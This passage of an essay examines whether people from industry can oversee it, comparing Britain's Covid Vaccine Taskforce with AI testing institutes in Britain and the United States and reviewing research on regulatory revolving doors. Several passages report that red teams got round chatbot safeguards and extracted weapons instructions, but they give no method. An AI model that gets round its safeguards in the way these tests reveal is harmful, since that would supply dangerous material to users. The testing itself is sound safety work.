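The British regulator eventually approved all seven. It is far more likely that the estimates were too low than that Clive Dix's team chose brilliantly, because even the more hopeful of those estimates implied a one in ten million chance of seven successes. Six of the seven vaccines targeted the same surface protein of the virus, so once one had worked, the others were likely to work too.

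Other buyers made similar choices. Warp Speed backed six of the same seven vaccines. The European Union, which negotiated mainly through officials from the Commission and its member states, eventually signed contracts for all seven. The British recruits still deserve credit for backing messenger RNA vaccines, the type made by Pfizer and Moderna, when no regulator had approved one. But a team of university scientists and experienced officials might well have chosen much the same vaccines.

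### Did early deals mean earlier doses?

Knowing the companies should have helped most with the timing of the deals. Britain signed with Pfizer at most six weeks before the European Union, and perhaps only eleven days before. The dates in the government's review suggest a lead of 16 weeks, but its date for Britain, 20 July, is for outline terms, and Britain did not sign the contract until October. Britain signed its supply agreement for the Oxford vaccine on 28 August, two weeks after the date the review gives for the European Union. It was the last of the five buyers listed to sign with Moderna, because the taskforce had turned down an early deal.

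The first injections depended on something else:

| Pfizer vaccine, 2020 | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 20 July (outline), October (contract) | 22 July | 11 November |
| Regulator's approval | 2 December | 11 December | 21 December |
| First doses outside trials | 8 December | 14 December | 27 December |

Britain and the European Union each began vaccinating six days after approval, so Britain started 19 days earlier only because its regulator approved the vaccine sooner. Buying the vaccine faster could not have brought the first dose forward, because the company's trial and the regulator's review determined the date.

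Recruiting from industry could have brought Britain more doses in the months that followed. Four of Britain's first five contracts gave it some form of priority over other customers. By the end of March 2021, nearly half the people in Britain had received a first dose, compared with roughly an eighth in the European Union. Part of the gap arose because health officials delayed second doses so that more people could have a first one. Britain also had a domestic supply of the Oxford vaccine.

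The vaccine supply is probably the best evidence that the recruits saved time. The taskforce paid to install larger bioreactors, the tanks in which the vaccine is grown, at Oxford Biomedica, which later made the active ingredient for over 76 million doses. It also reserved a factory in Wales, which put more than 87 million doses into vials. Ian McCubbin, who had spent his career manufacturing medicines, oversaw this work. But the manufacturers had started to organise before the government asked them to. Bingham traced their collaboration to February 2020, when their trade association reviewed what British plants could do.

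The government's review also credits close contact with suppliers. From December 2020 to April 2021, the taskforce and the companies met daily to discuss deliveries. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government had created the taskforce because Britain had no way for industry, universities and government to work together. People who had already worked with the companies could plausibly have found out sooner that a batch would be late. Nobody has measured how often this happened or how much time it saved.

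### The trouble with giving credit

Even a sharp improvement after May 2020 would be hard to attribute to the industry recruits, because other things changed at about the same time. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the relaunched steering group combined industry experts she chose with new civil servants who had particular skills. The relaunch also brought a new reporting line, and a budget of £5.2 billion soon followed.

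Britain's search for drugs to treat Covid offers a comparison, since it took place under the same government and in the same emergency. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) called that programme slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, with more limited results. It described Bingham and Dix as "the gold standard of independence and impact", but noted that the vaccine programme had received the highest priority and funding. From 2021 a former drug company executive, Eddie Gray, chaired the government's antivirals taskforce, so hiring from industry does not seem to explain the difference. Hallett viewed the treatments more favourably, citing an estimate that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that a British trial found to be effective, had saved 22,000 lives in the country by March 2021.

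The recruits would have been worth having even if they saved only a little time. Officials estimated the benefit of the taskforce's work at £11 billion or more, according to the National Audit Office. If the benefit was £11 billion, spread evenly over a year, about three days' worth would have equalled the taskforce's entire running cost. The extra doses of early 2021 probably covered that cost, even if the recruits were responsible for only a small part of them.

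### What the taskforce overlooked

Pfizer delivered its vaccine in packs of 975 doses, which had to stay below −60°C and lasted only five days once thawed. Choosing that vaccine therefore created a problem for the people who would take it to care homes. Yet the steering group set up in May 2020 had no member from the health department, the health service or Public Health England, the agency that already supplied 17 other vaccination programmes. Its only link to public health was a deputy chief medical officer.

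After a reorganisation in June, Public Health England complained that no one in the taskforce's senior groups had run a vaccination campaign. The health service told the National Audit Office that the taskforce consulted it regularly, but neither the health service nor Public Health England had regular senior representation on the programme board until September. By August, three organisations had set up separate deployment boards. None of this seems to have delayed the first injections, since the health service began them only six days after approval. The extra work of merging the three sets of plans that autumn is harder to measure.

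As a new buyer, the taskforce also lacked the licence needed to buy vaccines legally. Public Health England, the old buyer, held one and had to help the taskforce get its own.

Several factory investments disappointed. In May 2020 the government promised £93 million to enlarge the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre near Oxford and open it a year early, in summer 2021. By August 2020 it was expected to open only two or three months early. The government added £48 million in March 2021, and a year later the centre's board decided to sell it to a private manufacturer. The taskforce also spent £127 million on a plant in Braintree that Britain never needed for Covid vaccines.

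It would be unfair to blame the recruits for all of this. The department had planned to enlarge the Oxford centre before it set up the taskforce, so Bingham's team was not responsible for that decision, just as the timing means it can't take credit for the Oxford vaccine. Paying for spare factories that might stand idle was also sensible insurance, because in June 2020 officials put the chance of getting a successful vaccine to the British public on schedule at between 26 and 77 per cent.

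The taskforce was less successful at creating lasting capacity, one of its three objectives. According to a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, AstraZeneca abandoned a large expansion of its vaccine plant at Speke, near Liverpool, in January 2025. The company blamed a cut in the government's grant, and ministers blamed a cut in the company's research spending.

### Were the contracts skewed?

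No official inquiry has shown that an industry recruit steered a vaccine contract to a favoured company, but few have looked. The National Audit Office did not judge whether the British contracts were good value, and it left out individual prices to avoid weakening the government's position in other negotiations. The taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common numerical scale, which made it harder to see why one was chosen over another. Officials explained that ministers made decisions as information arrived and could not compare every type of vaccine at once.

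The purchase that looks most suspicious is the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK. Slaoui, Della Cioppa and Sir Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, had all worked for GSK, and Slaoui still held shares in it. Britain agreed outline terms for 60 million doses on 29 July 2020, and the United States announced a deal worth up to $2.1 billion two days later. The vaccine was the last of Britain's seven to win approval, in December 2022. By then the taskforce had cut the order to 7.5 million doses.

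But the European Union ordered up to 300 million doses of the same vaccine that September. In the summer of 2020 it looked like a safe choice because two experienced manufacturers were developing it with an established method. It was delayed mainly because an early version produced too weak an immune response in older people, which nobody could have known when the governments placed their orders.

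The National Audit Office's totals also allow a rough check on price. Britain's five signed contracts covered 267 million doses for £2.9 billion, or about £11 a dose. Two outline deals, one with Sanofi and GSK and the other with Janssen, raised the totals to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion, so the extra 90 million doses would have cost about £9 each. That is an average, so one deal could have been expensive and the other cheap, and the vaccines were of different types. Still, the figures give no sign that GSK's former employees had overpaid.

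In June 2020 the US government agreed to pay the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions $628 million, mostly to reserve manufacturing capacity for Covid vaccines at its Baltimore plant. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official whose office oversaw the contract, had once been a consultant to the company. Past ties may have helped Emergent, but it was also one of the few companies with a large plant that the government had already helped to pay for. De Notaristefani, the government's recruit from industry, warned in June 2020 that the plant was short of trained staff and would need close monitoring. A House investigation reported in 2022 that quality failures at Emergent had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses.

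### Somebody else judged the vaccines

Neither taskforce could declare a vaccine safe. That was up to the medicines regulators, the MHRA in Britain and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard at its opening hearing on vaccines that Britain's first vaccine was authorised for temporary supply on the MHRA's recommendation, after further expert advice. Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, had helped to plan Warp Speed but soon went back to the agency. His return kept the official who would judge the vaccines separate from the people buying them.

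The FDA showed that it could delay the buyers. Warp Speed had ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca when a volunteer in the company's British trial fell ill in September 2020. The British trial restarted within days, but the FDA kept the American one on hold for about six weeks, and the vaccine never received American authorisation. In October the agency also told companies to follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the final dose before they applied for authorisation. The White House objected because this made a vaccine before the presidential election impossible.

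The MHRA's reviewers had no vaccine purchases of their own to defend, although the regulator did have ties to industry. Companies' fees pay for much of its work, and Hallett praised it for working in partnership with them. The reviewers also had unusually clear evidence. In a large trial, some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a dummy injection, and neither they nor their doctors know who got which. The company must say in advance what will count as success. An adviser who was too fond of a vaccine could have persuaded ministers to order too much of it, but could not have changed how many people in each group fell ill.

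This is why the Covid programmes provide little evidence about whether industry recruits can be trusted to oversee an industry. Bingham and Slaoui could be enthusiastic about vaccines because it was someone else's job to be sceptical. The MHRA and the FDA offer better lessons about oversight, as they worked under the same time pressure but relied largely on permanent staff to judge the results.

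## Can people from AI companies oversee AI companies?

In Britain and the United States, medicines regulators that relied largely on permanent staff judged the Covid vaccines. Neither country had a regulator for advanced AI in 2023, so each set up a new institute and hired some of its testers from the companies whose models it would test. There is no public proof that these recruits were lenient towards their old employers, but the institutes keep so much of their work private that leniency would be hard to detect. In the United States, the clearest threat to the testers' independence in 2026 came from politicians.

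### Who does the testing

The AI Security Institute's senior scientists have the most experience at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Chris Summerfield have all worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though Summerfield is also an Oxford professor. Most of the managers came from government, including Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ. Some of the policy and strategy staff came from Downing Street and the national security agencies.

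Some testers did not come from the companies. Xander Davies, who is 25, leads the red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, The Star reported in May 2026. The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, so finding faults in an AI company's products evidently does not require a career inside one.

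The American institute also began with a mix of people from industry, academia and government. Its early staff included Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, Rob Reich from Stanford and Adam Russell from the University of Southern California. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the White House. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, to run it, and changed its mind within days.

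AISI grew quickly by civil service standards. When Ian Hogarth took charge of its predecessor in June 2023, the department responsible had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2026. The Vaccine Taskforce grew much faster, to about 200 people in eight months, but it could draw on a far larger industry and pay consultancies to lend it staff.

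The speed of AISI's testing may be a better measure of its expertise than the number of testers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. Officials new to the subject could hardly have worked that fast. But AISI was more than two years old by then, so some of the credit belongs to people it had trained itself.

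### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024, AISI asked the Commission for help. The people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's parent department argued that the work was urgent and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

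The Commission responded with "class approvals", which give a department permission to appoint several people under fixed conditions before it has chosen them, so it doesn't have to ask about each one. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored whom it hired. The Commission allowed only a small number of appointments at first, raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved, and has since extended the method to other organisations. Leung said the process "enabled us to compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, denied that it had lowered standards.

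The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 people whom AISI appointed in this way. It covers April to September 2025, although six entries are dated 24 October. The 15 include the heads of testing and of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), a chief information security officer and several engineers. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director, who runs a whole directorate, so AISI was giving some research engineers a director's pay or rank.

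All 15 posts are 24-month temporary appointments, and none is a secondment. This is an important difference from the war boards, where dollar-a-year executives had employers to go back to. Secondment is still common elsewhere in the British government. The same list includes 12 lawyers whom the Competition and Markets Authority borrowed for five to eight months, under a scheme for lawyers at British law firms. They will presumably return to firms whose clients the authority may investigate. AISI's 15 recruits are not obliged to return to any company, though some may hope to join one.

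The list understates how often AISI used exceptions because it leaves out lower grades, people whose names the government has redacted, and people who eventually declined the job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request covers some lower-grade appointments. Between 4 July and 19 August 2024, the department appointed five technical staff to the institute by exception, all below the senior civil service. It also took on an AI policy manager as a secondee but did not disclose the employer.

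Skipping open competition makes it easier for staff to hire people they already know. Because many AI experts have worked at the same few companies, this could strengthen the shared outlook that James Kwak described among bank regulators. AISI reduces the risk by advertising jobs on its website. But technical interviews test whether candidates are good at the work, and none of the safeguards in the Commission's account covers shareholdings in AI companies, so any check on those has to come from other rules.

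### A large pay cut

Someone who gave up a company package of £1 million a year for a two-year post at AISI's pay ceiling of £145,000 would lose about £1.7 million before tax. The government could not easily match that pay. Paying 100 technical staff £1 million each would cost £100 million a year, and AISI's annual budget is £66 million.

The pay cut should discourage people who mainly want money, which suggests that those who come care about the work. But people who have already made a fortune can accept it most easily, and in this field their fortune may come from shares in a company that AISI tests. Hogarth, the chair, had such a stake and sold it.

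Low pay could also make staff think more about their next job. A tester who earns £145,000 and knows that an AI company might pay ten times as much may not want a reputation there for being difficult. Yet someone who has already turned down millions from a company could probably get a similar offer again without favouring it. The pressure may be greater on younger staff who have never worked for a company and would like to.

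### Where the testers go next

Elizabeth Kelly made the best-known move from an institute to a company. She left the US AI Safety Institute in early 2025 and later that year joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested. She had come to the institute from government, so a ban on hiring from industry would not have prevented the move.

The fact that Kelly later took such a job is weak evidence that the prospect of it affected the institute's work, and Carpenter and Moss gave the same warning about the telecommunications commissioner who joined Comcast. In November 2024 Kelly's institute published tests of an Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which its staff got round the built-in safeguards in most cases. That result would not obviously have pleased a future employer, but it is only one report, and her staff did the testing.

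American law allows an official to take a job like this, but it permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they worked on, and bars senior ones from lobbying their old agency for a year. In Britain, senior civil servants may need their department's permission to take an outside job within two years of leaving, for example if they have had official dealings with the new employer. The department can attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying.

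Restrictions on lobbying address only part of the problem. A tester who has examined unreleased models from several companies knows things about each company that its rivals would like to know. That knowledge could make the tester valuable to a new employer even without any contact with former colleagues in government.

Some people who leave take jobs outside the companies. The Cabinet Office said Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Politicians can also go to work for the companies. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He has since said of AI safety that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

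There will soon be more evidence. If the 15 recruits on the Commission's list started at about the time the department reported them, their 24-month approvals will run out between April and October 2027. Unless AISI finds a way to keep them, it could lose its heads of testing and alignment within days of each other. A researcher could then check where all 15 went and whether those who joined companies had rated those companies' models more favourably in their last months in the job.

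### Two American directors in four months

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic when the Commerce Department picked him in April 2026 to direct what was then called CAISI. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Trump administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected somebody else. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. An earlier version of the Daily Signal article had said Burns would leave CAISI.

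The two accounts differ mainly on whether Burns had actually started. In both, the department chose a director and dropped him within days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Burns had just left Anthropic and might have favoured it as director, and a one-year recusal like the Justice Department's would have kept him away from one of the centre's most important subjects. Those are reasonable objections, but they apply to a recruit from any of the AI companies. If the reports are right, he was removed because he came from the one company that had fallen out with the government. A government that chooses testers on that basis gets people it agrees with politically, whether or not they are impartial about the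 models.

Chris Fall, who got the job instead, had no such connection to an AI company. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By then the centre had lost three chiefs in about a year. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in.

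In October the White House planned to move three senior officials out of the centre, by then called CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. The three were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would have been around the time Fall was appointed, so Fall may never have been fully in charge. A White House official attributed the move to poor co-ordination with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

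By November the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally, which divided opinion, according to ABC News. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needed.

Political control can help the industry as a whole. An administration that wants AI companies to grow quickly has a reason to suppress a bad test result, even if none of the testers has ever worked for those companies. In September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and he has not said how the government will check that they comply.

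In June, the Commerce Department cited national security and made Anthropic block foreign users from its two best models, Straight Arrow reported. The same department runs the testing centre, so a company in a dispute with the government might reasonably worry that officials would use a bad test result against it. That company could then submit fewer models, because review is voluntary under the executive order described in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

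### Britain's AI Taskforce

Britain has also moved its testers closer to the head of government. It did so openly, and there is no sign so far of pressure on their findings. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, launched an AI Taskforce to transform public services and promote economic growth. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the Vaccine Taskforce as one model for the new body, because it was powerful and clearly accountable to the prime minister.

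Most of the AI Taskforce's known leaders come from government. Lord (Patrick) Vallance, the chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads it and attends Cabinet. In August the government put a director general, Ollie Ilott, in charge of running it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott is a civil servant and was AISI's first director. Leung, the Taskforce's security adviser, is the only one of the four who has worked at a leading AI company. She was previously the prime minister's adviser on AI, succeeding the technology investor Matt Clifford. These appointments give little indication of who will do the daily work, and the Taskforce may yet recruit from the companies, as the body it was modelled on did.

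The Taskforce will lead the adoption of AI across the public sector, which will probably mean buying a lot from AI companies. In that respect it resembles the Vaccine Taskforce. But the medicines regulator sat outside the Vaccine Taskforce, which made it safer to let enthusiasts do the buying. The July announcement moved responsibility for AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the AI Taskforce. An official there who wants hospitals to start using a company's model by spring will not want to hear from AISI in February that the model has a serious flaw.

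The two may still work well together. AISI could warn the buyers about a weak product before they sign a contract, and ministers might take its findings more seriously if it is close by. But other governments have regretted combining promotion and oversight. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because people doubted that it could do both. Hiring staff with no ties to any company would not have solved that problem.

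### Do the findings favour the companies?

AISI has produced many findings that embarrass AI companies, covering every leading model it has tested. Its testers have got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. An institute that was protecting the companies would presumably produce few findings like these.

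One AI Security Institute study may have been commercially unwelcome to the leading AI companies, because it suggested that free models are catching up with the ones they sell access to. It compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the companies' closed models. On cyber tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

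But a finding that a model is dangerous does not always upset the company that made it. Anthropic had already described Mythos as too risky to release, so AISI was checking the company's own claim. In other tests, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. That is a warning to governments, but it could also impress a customer looking for a capable model. If a company declared a model safe and AISI publicly contradicted it by name before the launch, that would be stronger evidence of AISI's independence.

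AISI often deals with flaws more quietly. Davies said that the red team shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. Security researchers commonly work this way, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. But outsiders may then be unable to tell a strict tester from a lenient one. When a reporter watched Davies's colleagues extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot, The New York Times agreed not to name the system, for safety reasons, so readers did not learn which company was responsible.

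AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. The American centre has stopped publishing altogether, and Congress began asking why in August. There is no evidence that industry recruits were responsible, and the upheaval in the centre's leadership explains the timing at least as well. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might do that because good tests make its products safer, or because it would rather deal with a federal tester than a stricter regulator.

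An institute's choice of research topics can also reveal bias. AISI's examples of its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and the control of AI systems, but not discrimination, copyright or the market power of AI companies. Ministers made at least one of these choices. When they renamed the institute in 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other bodies, such as the competition authority, cover some of the missing subjects.

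Former company researchers may still have influenced the rest of the agenda. Many of them worried about losing control of advanced AI long before governments did, and would think it worth studying. The subject does not flatter the companies, because the research starts from the possibility that their systems will not do what the companies intend. But it does not address the outsider's question of whether companies should be building those systems at all.

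AISI's partnerships with companies are a more obvious weakness than its hiring. It has expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests, and says that working closely with companies lets it support their safety decisions. That may well make the models safer. But an accountant who helps prepare a company's books should not audit them, and AISI would have a similar problem if it had to judge a safeguard it had helped to design, because finding the safeguard poor would mean admitting that its own advice was poor.

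In November 2026, three years after AISI opened, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed independent verification of companies' safety claims among the gaps in British regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

AISI could learn more about its own bias by removing the companies' names from its records of past tests and asking staff to rate how serious each failure was. If former employees of a company consistently rated its failures as less serious than their colleagues did, but agreed with them about other companies' failures, that would be good evidence of favouritism. If they rated every company's failures as less serious than staff from universities or GCHQ did, a shared outlook would be the more likely explanation. Some former employees might recognise their old company's model from its answers, and AISI might need several years of tests to detect a small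 difference. But it already has the records and the staff, and it could publish the average ratings without revealing anything useful to attackers.

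## What studies of the revolving door have measured

Researchers have compared how officials treat past or future employers with how they treat everyone else. They have done this in institutions older than AISI, where hundreds of people have made thousands of similar decisions and then changed jobs. Most of the studies follow officials who leave for industry. A few follow people who come from industry, and these bear more directly on whether a crash programme should recruit such people.

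### Leniency or a display of skill

The prospect of a job in industry could make officials go easy on possible employers, as critics fear, or enforce the rules harder to show their ability. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) takes the case for strictness from two economic models published in 1995. Officials gain by mastering the rules if a company wants someone who understands them. But if the company wants someone who can influence former colleagues, officials have more reason to make friends than to win cases.

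To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know who made each decision and where that person went next. The best comparison is between how an official treated the future employer and how the same official treated other companies with similar cases. This allows for officials who were lenient, or talented, with everybody. Timing also helps, since officials have most reason to please companies when those companies are hiring. The researcher also needs some later measure of quality, because a favourable decision may have been correct.

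### People on their way out

The US patent office offers unusually good data of this kind. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Law firms handle most applications for inventors. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not pick the easy ones from a firm they liked.

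Patent examiners who later left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents than they granted other firms, a difference of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points when the overall grant rate was 63 per cent. They also favoured other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work, by about half as much. The favouritism averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 in weak ones. Later patents cited the favoured ones 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

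Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners who later left were more generous to firms near the universities where they had studied, while examiners who stayed were not. They looked at universities because people often take jobs near their old one. The pattern is hard to explain by supposing that examiners admired a firm's work and for that reason both approved its applications and went to work there.

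Credit analysts at private rating agencies show a similar but weaker bias. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, but not those of other companies they rated. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

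The economist Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts at the rating agency Moody's who later joined investment banks had been more accurate, on average, than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. They were no more accurate than their colleagues on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. ProMarket reported that their accuracy on those securities fell in their last year at Moody's.

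Both predictions can therefore be true of the same person, who does good work in general but is lenient towards one company. The patent examiners also fit this description. Patents granted by examiners who later joined law firms, apart from those granted to future or likely employers, received 6 to 9 per cent more citations from later patents than their colleagues' patents did.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, seem to have been tougher if they later joined law firms that specialise in defending clients against it. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for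 private law firms, and as a group they differed little from the rest. But those who joined the specialist defence firms had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28 per cent higher for lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work than for those who joined a middling firm.

This study could not test favouritism towards a future employer as directly as the patent study did, because none of the lawyers joined a firm they had faced in court. The SEC also does not reveal which companies it investigated and decided not to charge, so the study could not detect leniency at that stage. There were still some signs of influence. Law firms that had hired more of the SEC's lawyers secured lower damages for their clients, though they did no better on the other two measures.

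Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the CVs of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators from a networking website. They had no data on individual decisions, so they compared the regulators' job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, similarly suggest that senior regulators use active enforcement to signal their competence.

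Banks under heavy enforcement need more people who know the rules, regardless of how those people behaved in office. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve". Toughness in office also would not always serve the public. Lucca and colleagues prefer the explanation that regulators favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them.

### People arriving from industry

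Probably the best study of recruits from industry is *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), which examines the SEC accountants who check companies' published accounts. Most of these accountants used to work for one of the four big accounting firms, which audit most listed companies, so they often reviewed accounts that a former employer had audited. The researchers obtained the work histories of more than 250 of them and studied over 19,000 reviews. To see what the reviewers had missed, the researchers looked at accounts that companies later had to correct.

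*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that SEC review teams with no tie to a company's auditor flagged an error 32 per cent of the time, while teams that included a former employee of the auditor flagged it 16 to 19 per cent of the time. The researchers' 2024 summary put the reduction at about 30 per cent, so its size is less certain than its direction. Reviewers with a tie asked fewer questions about items that turned out to be wrong and accepted companies' answers more readily. The effect was strongest in these reviewers' first three to five years at the SEC.

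Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, stresses that the bias appeared even when reviewers had no financial stake and no continuing relationship with the firm. She suspects that it was subconscious, the word the Truman Committee used for its executives in 1942. The reviewers were more lenient when their former firm had done the audit. This differs slightly from the shared outlook Kwak described, which should favour a whole industry.

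The study compares accountants reviewing their old firm's audits with accountants reviewing another firm's. Many in the second group had also come from the big firms, so the study does not show that the SEC should have hired other people. A reviewer with no auditing experience might have caught fewer errors than either group.

Blann (2023), in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, gives some support to that possibility. Most SEC regional directors had never worked in finance. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Blann finds that directors who had worked in finance opened 62 per cent more investigations than those who had not, or four to five extra per office each year. Their investigations were also more efficient and more consequential. DeHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC trial lawyers hired from law firms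 and the agency's other trial lawyers, but had work histories for fewer than a third of their observations.

Unlike these recruits, the dollar-a-year executives had not left their old employers. One of the few studies to measure the effect of such a continuing tie comes from Germany, where the accounting enforcement panel allowed its senior officials to sit on the boards of listed companies while in office. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* (Heese 2022) found that companies became less likely to face enforcement after they appointed one of these officials. Better accounting does not explain the change, because auditors became more likely to qualify their approval of the companies' accounts and statistical signs of manipulation increased. The Truman Committee therefore had good reason to worry more about company salaries than about industry experience.

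### Why the results differ

Patent examiners have a lot of discretion. A supervisor must approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and rejecting a junior's work slows the unit down. According to Cox and Thomas's *Revolving Elites* (2019), SEC staff work together, and managers at several levels review their work. An SEC lawyer who wanted to go easy on a company would often need colleagues' cooperation.

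Officials can also demonstrate their skill only to people who see their work. A law firm that loses a large case to the SEC knows who beat it, and so do its competitors. But when an examiner rightly rejects a weak application, hardly anyone notices except the firm that filed it, and that firm is unlikely to welcome the decision.

The most important difference may be whether officials judge their future employer. Examiners and credit analysts did, and they favoured it. The SEC's lawyers sued companies, then went to work for law firms that defended other companies against the SEC. Those firms had little reason to resent a lawyer who had been hard on another firm's client.

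Many moves out of government involve no such conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports on 6,430 directors and executives of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. It found that 495 had worked in government, but only 128 of them had stayed in the same sector. A count of everyone who has passed through the revolving door is therefore a poor measure of how many had a chance to favour their next employer.

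### What carries over to a crash programme

Recruits to a crash programme often have a lot of discretion, as Clive Dix's team did when it narrowed the list of vaccines. In this respect they are more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers, which suggests they would tend to be lenient.

The small number of employers in AI also suggests a risk of leniency. A tester at AISI may judge nearly every company that could offer a comparable job, and the examiners were generous to neighbouring firms, which suggests that a tester's leniency could extend to all of these companies. The credit analysts are a reason for doubt, since they favoured only the company they joined. Recruits to the vaccine taskforce had more choice of employer, because many drug and biotechnology companies had nothing to sell to it.

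Secrecy could encourage testers to be lenient or to show their skill. The public cannot see a lenient judgement in a private report, but AISI shares the results with the company, so a skilful attack on its model could impress a future employer. A tester could do both by finding ten flaws and calling none of them serious enough to delay the launch.

Short appointments may worsen these problems. The SEC accountants' bias was strongest in their first three to five years, and AISI's 24-month recruits will leave before that period ends unless AISI keeps them on. Kempf's analysts got worse at judging future employers in their final year, which would be half of a 24-month appointment.

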